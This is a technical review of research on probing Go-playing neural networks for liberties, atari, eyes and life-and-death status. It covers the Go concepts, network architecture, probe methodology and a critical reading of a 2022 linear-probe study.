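# Probing Go-playing networks for liberties, atari, eyes and life-and-death status

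## Liberties, eyes, Go networks and probes

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Each tries to control more of the board than the other, and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals. Its successors are now far stronger than any human. These programs combine a search through possible continuations with a neural network, which turns a board position into probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win.

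Human players discuss Go positions in terms of liberties, eyes, and life and death, but a network trained on millions of games against itself might not represent anything similar. Researchers have looked for these concepts by training small classifiers, called probes, to recover them from a network's internal activations, and by altering the activations to see whether the preferred move changes. They want to know at which layers a concept appears, and whether a network evaluates a group's status using local information or the whole board. The work also has a practical motivation, because superhuman programs sometimes rate a very large group as safe just before it dies, particularly when its stones form a ring.

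There is little direct evidence. Nobody seems to have published a systematic layer-by-layer probe of a strong engine for exact liberty counts or proved life-and-death status.

### Chains, liberties and atari

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a chain; diagonal contact doesn't count. An empty point next to any stone in the chain is a liberty of the whole chain, and when the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain is captured and removed from the board. Under the rules in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete for Exponential Space* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026), a player may not place a stone that would have no liberties unless it captures something. Some rule sets allow such self-capture, including the Tromp–Taylor rules described in *Go Basics* (Hayward, 2022), but this rarely affects which groups live.

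A group is one or more chains that live or die together, whether or not solid lines of stones connect them. English terminology is inconsistent, and Landman (1996), in *Eyespace Values in Go*, found writers using "chain", "string", "block", "group" and "army" for the same object.

A chain with exactly one liberty is in atari, and the move that puts it there is also called atari. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, a 2026 set of test tasks for Go players built on language models, gives two nearly identical positions as an example. In one, Black's move leaves a White chain with a single liberty. In the other, one black stone is on a different point, White has an extra liberty, and the same move does not give atari. Such a pair is useful for testing a network because atari changes while almost everything else on the board stays the same.

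Counting a chain's liberties takes a flood fill. The fill starts from any stone in the chain and checks its four neighbours. It adds each unvisited neighbour of the same colour to a list of stones to visit and each empty neighbour to a set of liberties, then repeats this for every stone on the list. The liberty count is the size of the set. Using a set avoids double-counting a point that touches more than one stone of the chain. For example, in an L of three stones on an open board, the corner stone has two empty neighbours and the other two stones have three each, which adds up to eight. The chain has only seven liberties, because the point inside the elbow touches both arms and is counted twice in that total.

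This discrepancy matters for networks because their basic operation is a weighted sum over a neighbourhood. The correct count depends on whether two stones belong to the same chain, and the stones that connect them may be far away. Counting each empty point once, however many black stones it touches, gives the right total for the L but not if its corner stone is removed. The other two stones are then separate chains with four liberties each, and the point in the elbow counts once for each chain.

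### Eyes, false eyes and seki

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses and that the opponent can't safely fill. If a Black chain encloses only one empty point, White can fill all the outside liberties and then play in the eye. That move is legal because it takes Black's last liberty and captures the chain. If the group has two separate eyes, a White stone in either one has no liberties and captures nothing, because Black still has a liberty in the other. White would have to play both points at once to capture the group, so it is safe forever.

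Not every enclosed point is a real eye. Compare these two corners, where X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point:

```
3  .  .  .  .  .        3  .  .  .  .  .
2  X  X  X  X  .        2  X  O  X  X  .
1  .  X  .  X  .        1  .  X  .  X  .
   a  b  c  d  e           a  b  c  d  e
```

On the left, Black has a single chain with eyes at a1 and c1, so it lives. On the right, White holds b2, and Black's stones form three separate chains. White can play a3 to put the stone at a2 in atari, then capture it by playing a1. If Black fills a1 to save the stone, Black still loses the eye. Players call such a point a false eye.

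The traditional test for false eyes is local. The eye's owner must control the points directly next to it and enough of its diagonal points: one if the eye is in the corner, two on the edge, and three in the middle of the board. In the right-hand diagram, b2 is a diagonal point of both a1 and c1, so both eyes fail.

Landman points out that this test can give the wrong answer. Suppose Black's stones ran in an unbroken line from a2, around a large White group that includes b2, and back down to d2. The stone at a2 would then belong to a long chain that touches both a1 and c1, so White could not legally play at either point, and Black would live with two eyes that the local test classifies as false. This is very rare in real games, though Landman cites a professional game from 1988 where it happened. The case is still awkward for anyone studying networks, because the immediate surroundings of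 the two eyes are the same in the dead position and the living one, and the positions differ only in stones far away.

A group can also live without two eyes. In seki, or mutual life, two opposing groups share liberties that neither player can safely fill, because whoever plays there first puts their own stones in atari. Both sides leave the area alone and both groups stay on the board.

A group's fate often depends on whose turn it is. If Black's only eye space is three empty points in a row, Black can play in the middle and make two eyes, or White can play there and leave only one. Landman values this shape at one and a half eyes. Eyes from different parts of the board also add up. Landman examined 585 published life-and-death problems and found 61 where the group seemed to have two independent places to make eyes. Judging one of these problems correctly requires combining information from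 both places.

Researchers who need labels for thousands of positions usually use a cruder definition of an eye. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, label as an eye any connected set of empty points completely surrounded by stones of one colour, with no enemy stones inside. The rule is quick to apply and unambiguous, but it accepts both false eyes in the right-hand diagram and rejects an eye that contains a dead enemy stone. A probe that predicts this label well has detected enclosure, but it may not be able to tell whether a group is alive.

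### Benson's algorithm and where search takes over

In 1976 David Benson gave an exact test for the strongest kind of safety, where a chain survives even if its owner passes on every turn. To run it for Black, divide all the points without black stones into connected regions, which may have White stones in them. A region is vital to a chain if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that chain. Then repeat two steps until nothing changes:

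1. Strike out every Black chain with fewer than two vital regions.
2. Strike out every region that touches a chain already struck out.

The chains that remain are unconditionally alive. In the left-hand diagram, the single Black chain has two vital regions, a1 and c1, so the algorithm stops at once. In the right-hand diagram, the stone at b1 has two vital regions, but the stone at a2 has only a1, and the three stones at c2, d2 and d1 have only c1. The algorithm removes those two chains and both regions, then removes b1 on the next pass. If the long loop of Black stones is added around the White group, the loop and b1 each have two vital regions, and the algorithm removes nothing. Benson's algorithm therefore handles the loop correctly, unlike the diagonal test.

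Benson's algorithm can't recognise ordinary life. Four empty points in a row are enough for Black to live, because if White plays one of the middle points, Black plays the other and has two eyes. But the four points form a single region, so the algorithm rejects the chain. Müller's *Counting the Score* distinguishes Benson's safety from safety under alternating play, where the defender can answer each move. Müller's program Explorer needs extra rules and local searches to establish safety under alternating play.

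A safe chain also doesn't guarantee safe territory. In one of Müller's examples, White can't capture the Black stones surrounding an area but can still live inside it in seki. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) encountered a related problem under the rule that forbids repeating any earlier whole-board position. A region can be vital in Benson's sense even if a White stone inside it sits on a point that touches no Black stone. Once Black captures that stone, White can play there again. Their solver therefore requires every point of the region, empty or occupied, to touch the chain. Researchers choosing labels therefore first need to decide whether a label describes the stones or the space around them.

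Determining life-and-death status in general requires search. A group is alive if, for every first move by the attacker, the defender has a reply that works against every second move, and so on to the end. Bläser and Czerner cite a proof by Crâşmaru that such problems are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as anything a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the board. No known method solves them quickly on large boards. Even on the empty 5×5 board, Kharma and Schintke's solver took 16 minutes on six processor threads, a twentyfold improvement. A single enclosed corner is much easier to solve than a whole game, so exact labels are feasible for selected problems.

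Solvers are useful because human answer keys contain mistakes, or at least omissions. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran solvers on seven problems from a well-known dictionary by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. For two of the problems, the solvers' answers differed from the printed ones.

A group's life-and-death status can also depend on other groups. Müller gives a position with two corners that are each safe on their own, but a single move threatens both and White can save only one.

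### Capturing races and ladders

In a capturing race, two opposing groups that each lack two eyes try to capture each other, and the first to run out of liberties dies. Counting liberties decides the simplest races, in which neither group has an eye and the groups share no liberties. If Black has $m$ liberties and White has $n$, Black needs $n$ moves to capture and White needs $m$. Black therefore wins if $n \le m$ when moving first, but only if $n < m$ when moving second. An error of one liberty can change the result, so races test counting much better than quiet positions do. Shared liberties and eyes make the count more complicated and can lead to seki. Müller's Explorer settles some races with fixed rules but has to search in others.

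A ladder is a repeated atari. The defender extends from atari and gets two liberties, the attacker fills one of them, and the defender extends again, so the chain grows diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures it. If it first runs into a stone of the defender's colour, which may be fifteen lines from where the ladder began, the chain gains an extra liberty and escapes.

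Labelling a ladder properly requires playing it out, trying the attacker's alternatives at each step until the chain dies or escapes. Deciding whether a chain can escape is again PSPACE-complete in general, as Bläser and Czerner report, though typical ladders have few branches and are easy to read. Tomlin and colleagues instead use a local label, marking a point if it is the only liberty of a friendly chain and playing there would give the chain exactly two liberties, excluding trivial cases along the edge. This label picks out moves that start or continue a ladder, but it doesn't depend on the distant stone that decides the outcome.

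### What an AlphaGo-style network computes

Most later Go networks are modeled on AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 without human games. Its input is a stack of 19×19 grids of zeros and ones, called planes. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) lists seventeen planes: eight mark one side's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the other side, and one indicates whose turn it is.

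The planes first pass through a convolutional layer. Such a layer computes many board-shaped maps of numbers, called channels, and it computes each number from a small window of the layer below. For a 3×3 window, channel $k$ at point $(i,j)$ is

$$z_k(i,j) = \beta_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{k,c,u,v}\; x_c(i+u,\,j+v),$$

where $x_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer below and the weights $w$ are the same at every point of the board. A rectifier then replaces negative numbers with zero.

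A tower of residual blocks follows this layer, with 19 blocks in the smaller AlphaGo Zero and 39 in the larger (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Each block applies two 3×3 convolutions with 256 channels and adds the result to its input. Because of this addition, information present early in the tower can persist to the top unless a later block cancels it.

The tower feeds two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, and the value head gives a number for the expected result. Training pushes the policy toward the moves that a tree search favored and the value toward the game's actual result. Neither target includes liberties or eyes, so if the network computes them, it does so because they help with prediction.

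KataGo, the open-source program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), adds an output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. This bears directly on life and death, because if White is going to capture a Black group, the points under it will usually end up as White's. Finding group status with a probe is therefore less surprising in KataGo, which was trained to predict something close to it, than in a network trained only on moves and winners.

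### How far a stone's influence travels

A 3×3 convolution moves information one point in any direction, diagonals included. The first layer gives each point a reach of 1, and each residual block adds 2. After $b$ blocks the reach is

$$r(b) = 1 + 2b.$$

On a 19×19 board, the centre point is 9 steps from the edge, so four blocks are enough for activations there to depend on every stone. A corner point is 18 steps from the far side. Eight blocks have a reach of 17, one step too few, and nine have a reach of 19, which covers the board from any point. AlphaGo Zero's 19-block tower has a reach of 39, so most of its blocks come after the whole board is within range.

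KataGo doesn't fit the formula. Its first layer uses a 5×5 window, so convolution alone gives a reach of $2b+2$, and eight blocks span the board. Two or three of its blocks also use global pooling, which takes the mean and maximum of certain channels over the whole board and feeds those numbers back to every point. From then on, each point can depend on every stone, however few blocks there are. But the pooled numbers carry little information about location. A maximum can show that some chain is in atari, but not by itself which one. Even so, Wu found that without global pooling, training took about 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength.

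Reach sets an upper limit on what a layer can depend on, but it doesn't show that the layer can do the computation. A flood fill has to follow the chain, and a chain can be far longer than the board is wide. If Black stones fill every second row, and one stone joins each filled row to the next at alternate ends, they form a snake of 199 stones. Even cutting diagonally around the corners, it takes 180 steps to get from one end to the other. The larger AlphaGo Zero tower has 79 convolutions including the first. If each one passed a message one step along the chain, the message would not get halfway. No sensible game produces such a snake, and a network might learn a faster method than passing messages step by step. Still, winding chains of forty stones are common in real games, and a network can have both ends of one within reach many layers before it could have computed that they connect.

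Loops of stones create a different difficulty. A flood fill marks each stone it visits and stops when it reaches a marked one. A network that passes running totals from stone to stone has no obvious way to mark visited stones, so a total could keep circulating around the loop.

### Which networks receive liberties as input

Some designers compute the liberties in ordinary code and give them to the network as input. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) describes a plain encoding with three planes and another with seven, where separate planes mark each side's stones with one, two, and three or more liberties. Tomlin and colleagues used the seven-plane version for their imitation network, which learns to copy human moves. KataGo receives more precomputed features. Wu lists planes for stones with one, two and three liberties, stones that a ladder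 can capture, moves that capture in a ladder, and areas that a version of Benson's algorithm proves safe.

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of the AlphaZero method, takes seventeen input planes with a partial history of the game, according to Tomlin and colleagues. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaGo Zero closely, takes eighteen. The extra plane helps the network detect the edge of the board. Convolutions fill the space beyond the edge with zeros, and a zero also means "no stone here", so a stone on the edge can look as if it had a liberty off the board. A plane full of ones makes the edge visible, but AlphaGo Zero's single turn plane contains ones only when Black is to move, which gave Black a slight advantage. Leela Zero's two turn planes remove that advantage. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) uses only two input planes, one for stones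 and ko (the ban on immediate recapture) and one for the turn, and its network outputs a value for each possible move instead of a policy and a single value.

| Network | Input planes | Liberties supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey, seven-plane encoding | 7 | Yes: 1, 2, 3 or more |
| KataGo | 18, plus 10 numbers for the whole board | Yes: 1, 2, 3 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 17 | No |
| ELF OpenGo | 17 | No |
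| Leela Zero | 18 | No |
| *Self-play Experience Replay* | 2 | No |

What a successful probe for atari would mean depends largely on this column. In KataGo, whether a stone is in atari is one of the inputs. A probe can copy that plane with a single weight before the network has done any computation, and because blocks add to their inputs, the plane may still be recoverable at the top of the tower. Success there shows that the network has preserved information it was given. In ELF OpenGo or Leela Zero, the input at a given point encodes the colour of the stone, roughly how long it has been there and whose turn it is. If a probe can read the liberty count of a long chain from the activations at one of its stones, the network must have gathered that information from elsewhere on the board.

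Probing for liberties can still be informative in networks that receive them as input. KataGo's input planes only mark counts up to three, so a probe that separated five liberties from eight would have detected something the network computed itself. KataGo's other added input features call for the same caution. Decoding unconditional life from KataGo, for example, is about as uninformative as decoding atari, because the network receives both as input.

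Supplying these features apparently still speeds up training for stronger programs, although networks trained by self-play eventually learn to manage without them. When Wu removed all of KataGo's Go-specific inputs, together with two small rules about passing, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach a given strength.

### Probes, scores and baselines

Write $h_\ell(p)$ for the list of channel values at point $p$ in layer $\ell$. In AlphaGo Zero that is 256 numbers. A linear probe, also called a logistic probe, estimates the probability that a concept holds at $p$ as

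$$\hat y(p) = \sigma\big(w^\top h_\ell(p) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The experimenter freezes the network and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to minimise

$$-\sum \big[\,y \log \hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A probe with one hidden layer has an extra step in the middle:

$$\hat y(p) = \sigma\big(v^\top \max(0,\; A\,h_\ell(p) + a) + b\big).$$

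The choice between a linear probe and one with a hidden layer matters for counts. Suppose a network stored the number of liberties as a quantity that grows along one direction in its activations. A linear probe could separate "two or fewer" from "three or more" with one threshold, but it couldn't pick out "exactly two", which lies between two thresholds. A probe with a hidden layer could. So a linear probe may fail on a concept that the network represents neatly. But a more flexible probe may compute the concept itself, in which case its accuracy is evidence about the probe rather than the network.

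Some labels belong to the whole board, such as whether any chain is in atari. The simplest whole-board probe uses the same formula but replaces $h_\ell(p)$ with the concatenated activations of all 361 points. With 256 channels, this probe has 92,416 weights, enough to fit many chance patterns in a modest dataset. Averaging each channel over the board first reduces this to 256 weights but discards location. Per-point probes avoid both problems and can test a particular chain, but a fifty-stone chain then contributes fifty copies of the same label. Sampling one stone per chain is a sensible precaution against this duplication. Keeping all positions from one game in either the training set or the test set is also sensible, since consecutive positions differ by little more than a stone.

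The usual score is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac12 P(s^+ = s^-).$$

If two chains in atari score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other chains score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one chain in atari and one that isn't. The chain in atari scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy is misleading because most concepts are rare. If 2% of chains are in atari, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

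A probe's AUC is hard to interpret without a baseline. The most important baseline is the same probe trained on the raw input planes. If it scores as well as the probe trained on the network's activations, the layers have added nothing that the probe can detect. Tomlin and colleagues include this baseline by treating the board as layer 0 and fitting a separate logistic regression at every layer.

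The next baseline is a network of the same design with random weights. It can be hard to beat because random convolutions still mix each point with its neighbours, and a probe can often find a usable combination of the results, especially for small local patterns. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence of learning.

Another check is to shuffle the labels at random among the positions and retrain the probe. It should then score about 0.5 on new games, and a higher score suggests a leak between training and test data. A high score on the training data shows that the probe has enough capacity to memorise. A stricter version gives each local arrangement of stones a random label that stays the same wherever the arrangement appears. A probe that can predict these labels in new games is memorising patterns, and could be doing the same with the real concept. Tomlin and colleagues, whose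 labels include words from human comments on games, use ordinary words such as "the" and "looking" as controls to check whether any word would have been predictable.

A probe that beats these comparisons shows only that the information is present in the activations. Later layers may not use the direction $w$ that the probe found, because skip connections can carry a feature past blocks that do not act on it. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the concept, such as a fight in progress or a recent move nearby, and matched pairs help check for this. Tomlin and colleagues describe linear probing as a correlational method. To show that a network uses a concept, an experimenter has to change the relevant activations, or the one stone that matters, and check whether the move probabilities change too. Research on Hex and chess networks gives reasons not to assume the result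 in advance.

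## Linear probes for atari, eyes and other Go terms in two policy networks

Tomlin and colleagues (2022) seem to have published the only study that trained probes for human Go concepts on every layer of a Go network. They probed one network of club-player strength and one superhuman network. Most of their labels came from human reviewers' written comments on games. This gave them hundreds of thousands of examples and let them include terms that nobody can define by a rule, but it also makes the scores hard to interpret.

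### Labels from comments and from the board

The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran from 1994 to 2016. Members submitted their games, and a reviewer with a higher rating commented on the moves in English. The collection has roughly 10,000 games, of which 9,524 were on 19×19 boards. Those 9,524 games have 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

Tomlin and colleagues gave each comment a yes-or-no label for each of 30 Go terms, the ones from an online glossary that reviewers used most. "Atari", "eye", "alive", "life", "connected" and "ko" are on the list, but "liberty", "dead" and "ladder" are not. The most common terms appear in more than 15,000 comments, a little over 3% of the total.

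Sixty ordinary words serve as controls. Thirty are the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "white". The other thirty match the Go terms in frequency and include "question" and "opponents".

The study also derives four labels from the board itself. A cut is a move that stops the opponent from joining two separate groups on the next turn and has at least two liberties, so the opponent can't capture it immediately. A wall is a row or column of at least four connected stones of one colour. The study uses the simple rules described earlier for eyes and ladders. An eye is any empty region that one colour completely surrounds, and a ladder move extends a chain from exactly one liberty to exactly two.

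There is no such rule for atari, so every atari score in the study measures how well a probe predicts whether a reviewer used the word "atari".

### The two networks and their probes

The first network follows Clark and Storkey's design and learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games. It then played people and programs on the Online Go Server until its rating settled at 1 kyu, the rank of a strong club player, or about 1900 Elo. The second network, ELF OpenGo, learned by self-play. Its developers reported an Elo rating above 5000 from games against itself. Tomlin and colleagues call that figure inflated, but ELF OpenGo is still far stronger than the first network.

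The experimenters tested their logistic regressions at each layer with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. This required 940 classifiers per layer, ten for each of the 30 Go terms, 60 control words and four patterns.

For each label, they averaged the AUC over the ten folds at every layer and reported the highest average. They also recorded which layer scored highest and plotted the distribution of these peak layers to find where a concept is easiest to read.

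| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| "pincer" (attack on a corner approach) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "opponents" (control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| "ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "wall" | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "cut" | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "life" | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "connected" | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| "me" (Japanese for eye) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
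| "up" | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Average of 30 Go terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of 4 board patterns | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Go terms were easier to predict than control words (p = 1.8×10⁻⁵). The board patterns peaked in early layers of both networks. Most Go terms peaked in the middle or late layers, and in ELF their scores fell in the last few layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers encode high-level abstractions similar to those in human commentary.

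The study also compared the imitation network with a network of the same design and random weights. Go terms were more predictable from the trained network, with a p-value of 5.6×10⁻¹⁶. This is the study's best evidence that the network learned something relevant to these terms in training. But the paper doesn't give the size of the gap in AUC, and even a small gap can produce a tiny p-value. A signed-rank test on thirty pairs of scores can't produce a p-value below about 2×10⁻⁹, so this one must come from a different test or from counting folds or layers as separate observations. The paper reports no random-weight comparison for ELF, or for the board patterns in either network.

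### What an AUC of 0.73 means

ELF's probe for "atari" scores a random position whose comment uses the word above a random one whose comment doesn't about 73% of the time (an AUC of 0.73). This is clearly better than guessing, but it isn't much use for finding mentions of atari. If 30 of 1,000 comments contain the word, and the scores for positions with and without it follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 highest-scoring positions would include about 10 of the 30. Random selection would find 3, and a probe with an AUC of 0.98, the ELF average for board patterns, would find about 28.

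The labels limit how well any probe can do, so these results don't show that ELF represents atari poorly. Tomlin and colleagues point out that reviewers often mention things that didn't occur in the game and rarely mention an atari or an eye that everyone can see. In their example, a reviewer criticises a move for its bad shape and recommends a different one that would leave Black no sente moves, meaning moves that White has to answer. The comment counts as a positive example of "sente", although the reviewer says only that such moves would be absent from a position that never arose. Similarly, "alive" gets a positive label whether the reviewer thinks a group is alive, doubts it, or says that it isn't.

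A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. For a probe that can only output yes or no,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(t - f),$$

where $t$ is the share of positive examples that get a yes and $f$ is the share of negative examples that do. Suppose one position in five has a chain in atari, and reviewers use the word in 10% of those positions and 1% of the others. (These rates are invented, as the study has no count of ataris on the board.) About 71% of the comments with the word then belong to positions with an atari, against 19% of the comments without it. A probe that detected every atari on the board without error would score only 0.76.

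So a score of 0.73 could come from a network that represents atari almost perfectly, but a probe that has detected nothing about atari, eyes or life could also score in this range.

### How much the stage of the game explains

Reviewers use different words at different stages of a game. "Pincer", "joseki" (a standard corner sequence) and "fuseki" (the opening) have three of the four highest scores in the imitation network, and all three appear mainly in comments on the first few dozen moves. A probe can predict them fairly well by estimating how many stones are on the board.

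The words for life and death, by contrast, probably become more common as groups come under attack. Suppose reviewers comment equally often on each half of a game, and use "alive" in 1% of comments on the first half and 3% of comments on the second. Then 75% of the comments with "alive" come from the second half, compared with just under 50% of the comments without it. By the same formula, a probe that detects only which half the position comes from scores 0.63, the same as the imitation network's score for "alive".

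The control word "opponents" is a concrete example of this worry. It scores 0.89 in ELF, higher than every Go term except "pincer". Tomlin and colleagues plausibly suggest that such words correlate with certain Go concepts, but a word can also correlate with the move number or a particular reviewer's habits. The paper doesn't say whether the ten folds keep all the positions of one game together. If they don't, a probe could identify a game from nearly identical positions in its training data and predict the words that game's reviewer tends to use.

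The random-weight comparison partly answers this objection. A random network also preserves the number of stones, so the stage of the game should be readable from it too, but the trained network scored higher. The trained activations must therefore contain something besides the stone count that helps predict Go terms. The paper doesn't break the comparison down by word, so it isn't clear how much of this extra information concerns atari, eyes or life.

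The very high scores for board patterns should also be discounted. Each position gets a single label for each pattern, so the eye probe only has to predict whether there is an enclosed empty region anywhere on the board. Such regions are usually absent early in a game and nearly always present late in one. Walls also accumulate as a game goes on. A linear probe on the raw board can count stones, and that alone could give a high AUC for both patterns. This may help explain why scores for these patterns peak in such early layers, along with the reason Tomlin and colleagues give, that simple rules can extract the patterns from the board.

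### Liberties in the input and moves in the history

Linear probes score higher on ELF than on the imitation network, by 0.04 for "atari" and 0.06 for "eye". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that differences in how the two networks' inputs encode ko and liberties may explain these gaps. But the difference in liberties seems likely to make "atari" easier to predict from the imitation network, which receives liberty counts as input, while ELF has to compute them.

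ELF's other input, the recent history of the game, offers a better explanation. Reviewers mostly comment on the move just played. ELF's input shows whether a chain went into atari on the last move or has been in atari for thirty moves, and reviewers are much more likely to mention a new atari. Clark and Storkey left previous moves out of their design because they worried that a network would learn to play near the last move instead of evaluating the position. The imitation network therefore can't identify the move under discussion, even if its information about liberties is perfect.

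History may also explain the gap for "ko". The imitation network has a plane that marks the point where the ko rule forbids recapture. In a typical ko fight, one player captures, the other makes a threat elsewhere, the first answers, and the second recaptures. The ban applies in only one of every three positions, so the plane is blank in the other two, while ELF's history still contains the capture.

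For "overplay", a word for an overly aggressive move, ELF scores 0.70 and the imitation network 0.64, and neither input explains the gap. Tomlin and colleagues mention playing strength as a possible cause but don't claim to have confirmed it. A stronger network would plausibly carry more information about whether a move was too ambitious.

Strength seems to make little difference for most of the other words. ELF has the higher score for 24 of the 30 Go terms, but the average gap is only 0.02. The two networks' scores also have a correlation of 0.97, so the same words tend to be easy to predict from both. This similarity seems more likely to come from the labels than from the networks representing the same concepts, because both sets of probes use the same noisy comments, in which "me" is usually the English pronoun. The scores hardly distinguish an amateur-level network from a superhuman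 one, so they are unlikely to predict which mistakes either one makes.

### The ladder label is nearly an atari label

Of the four board patterns, ladders had by far the lowest scores in both networks, though ELF's ladder score was the higher of the two. Tomlin and colleagues connect the low scores to the well-known difficulty Go programs have with ladders, and add that their imitation network often misplayed them.

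This explanation doesn't fit the label very well. Ladders are hard to play because distant stones can decide them, but the study's rule doesn't depend on those stones. The rule only requires finding a chain in atari and checking that extending it gives exactly two liberties, a kind of condition that a linear probe can handle badly.

The ladder scores therefore come closest in the study to testing whether a network computes liberties. The paper plots them without listing their values, but the averages give a lower limit. Because no AUC can exceed 1, four patterns that average 0.98 must each score at least 0.90, even allowing for rounding. ELF doesn't receive liberties as input, yet a linear probe on some layer of ELF can tell, with an AUC of at least 0.90, whether the board contains a friendly chain that can escape from atari to exactly two liberties. The stage of the game is also a weaker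 explanation for the ladder scores than for the eye scores, because chains go in and out of atari throughout a game.

That is better evidence about atari than the 0.73 for the word itself, but the study doesn't separate chains by length, which is a serious gap. Most chains in atari are probably short. If a single stone has enemies on three sides and an empty point on the fourth, the first 3×3 convolution covers everything needed to recognise the atari, and a probe might be able to read it even from a random network. The results don't show whether ELF recognises atari in difficult cases, such as a chain of thirty stones whose last liberty is ten lines away from most of them.

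### One label for the whole board

Separating them would have required a different kind of label. The study's code, which AndreHe02 published as *go-probe*, stores one set of scores for each combination of fold, layer and label, and doesn't divide them by point or chain. If a reviewer writes that White's group in the lower left has only one eye, the whole position becomes a positive example of "eye", including a Black group in the upper right that has two. The trained probe therefore can't be used to determine the status of either group.

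This limits what we can learn from the results about the mistakes that make the question interesting. A strong program that loses a huge group may still evaluate the rest of the board well. A whole-board probe for "alive" could give the same output before and after the program misjudged that group, since other groups are alive in both cases.

### Later studies of Go engines

Both networks are from 2022 or earlier, and searches in English, Japanese and Chinese found no later study, including in 2025 and 2026, that trained probes on KataGo, Leela Zero or any other Go engine. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* combines the same commentary with rule-based atari labels, which the 2022 study lacked, but uses them to tune a language model.

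Most later probing studies of game-playing networks use games other than Go. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) fits linear probes to every layer of a network that plays the board game Hex, and trains a second set on control boards. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies linear probes to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a series of similar earlier studies on chess.

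Since 2022, researchers have used other methods to examine Go engines. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) compares KataGo's activations on nearly identical positions, and *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 blog post, alters activations in Leela Zero. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position from KataGo's ownership output rather than its hidden layers.

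A different approach avoids both hidden layers and human labels. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, broke KataGo's evaluation down into contributions from sets of stones. They picked ten stones, five of each colour, and treated the rest of the board as fixed background. Removing every possible combination of the ten gives 1,024 boards. Write $v(T)$ for the log-odds that White wins when only the stones in $T$ remain out of the ten. In the basic version of the method, the contribution of a set $S$ is

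$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For two stones $a$ and $b$, this is $v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$. It is zero if each stone adds the same amount with or without the other, and large if the stones matter mainly in combination. The full method also allows for sets in which any one stone is enough to produce the effect, and it searches for the split between combined effects and these any-one-stone effects that leaves the fewest large terms.

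Between 80% and 85% of the terms were negligible. Most of the important ones involved many stones, which makes them hard to interpret as shapes that recur from game to game. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to KataGo's training data, where the two sides nearly always have similar numbers of stones, so its evaluation becomes biased when one side has far more. When professional players examined the results, many of the contributions agreed with their understanding of the shapes, while a few conflicted with it.

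In principle this method could test for eyes, since the stones that enclose an eye should matter in combination. But it has no labels for eyes, liberties or life, and it can't show where in the network a computation happens. It also becomes impractical for large groups, because a group of thirty stones would require about a billion boards.

Anyone who probes a newer engine for liberties will have to decide what to count. David Wu, KataGo's author, argued in a comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* that networks probably track something closer to "fighting liberties" than literal liberties. A group's fighting liberties are the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture it. In his example, a group has two liberties, but one is an eye, and the opponent can't fill the other without first making a connecting move, so capturing the group takes three moves.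 If a network stored a three for this group, it would be scored as an error against labels that count literal liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group is involved in the fight. Wu recommends starting with eyes, because an eye is more clearly either present or absent and the network only needs to count to two.

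## How far small Go networks can see: eyes, capturing races and dead groups

To test whether a network has judged a particular group correctly, researchers can set up a position where the group needs one specific move to live and check whether the network gives that move a high probability. Whole-board labels can't show whether the network judged any one group correctly. David Wu ran such tests in 2017 and 2018, before releasing KataGo, on networks of roughly 4 to 12 residual blocks. His tests are the most direct evidence on whether a network evaluates a group's status locally or across the board, although most are single example positions that he published with the code.

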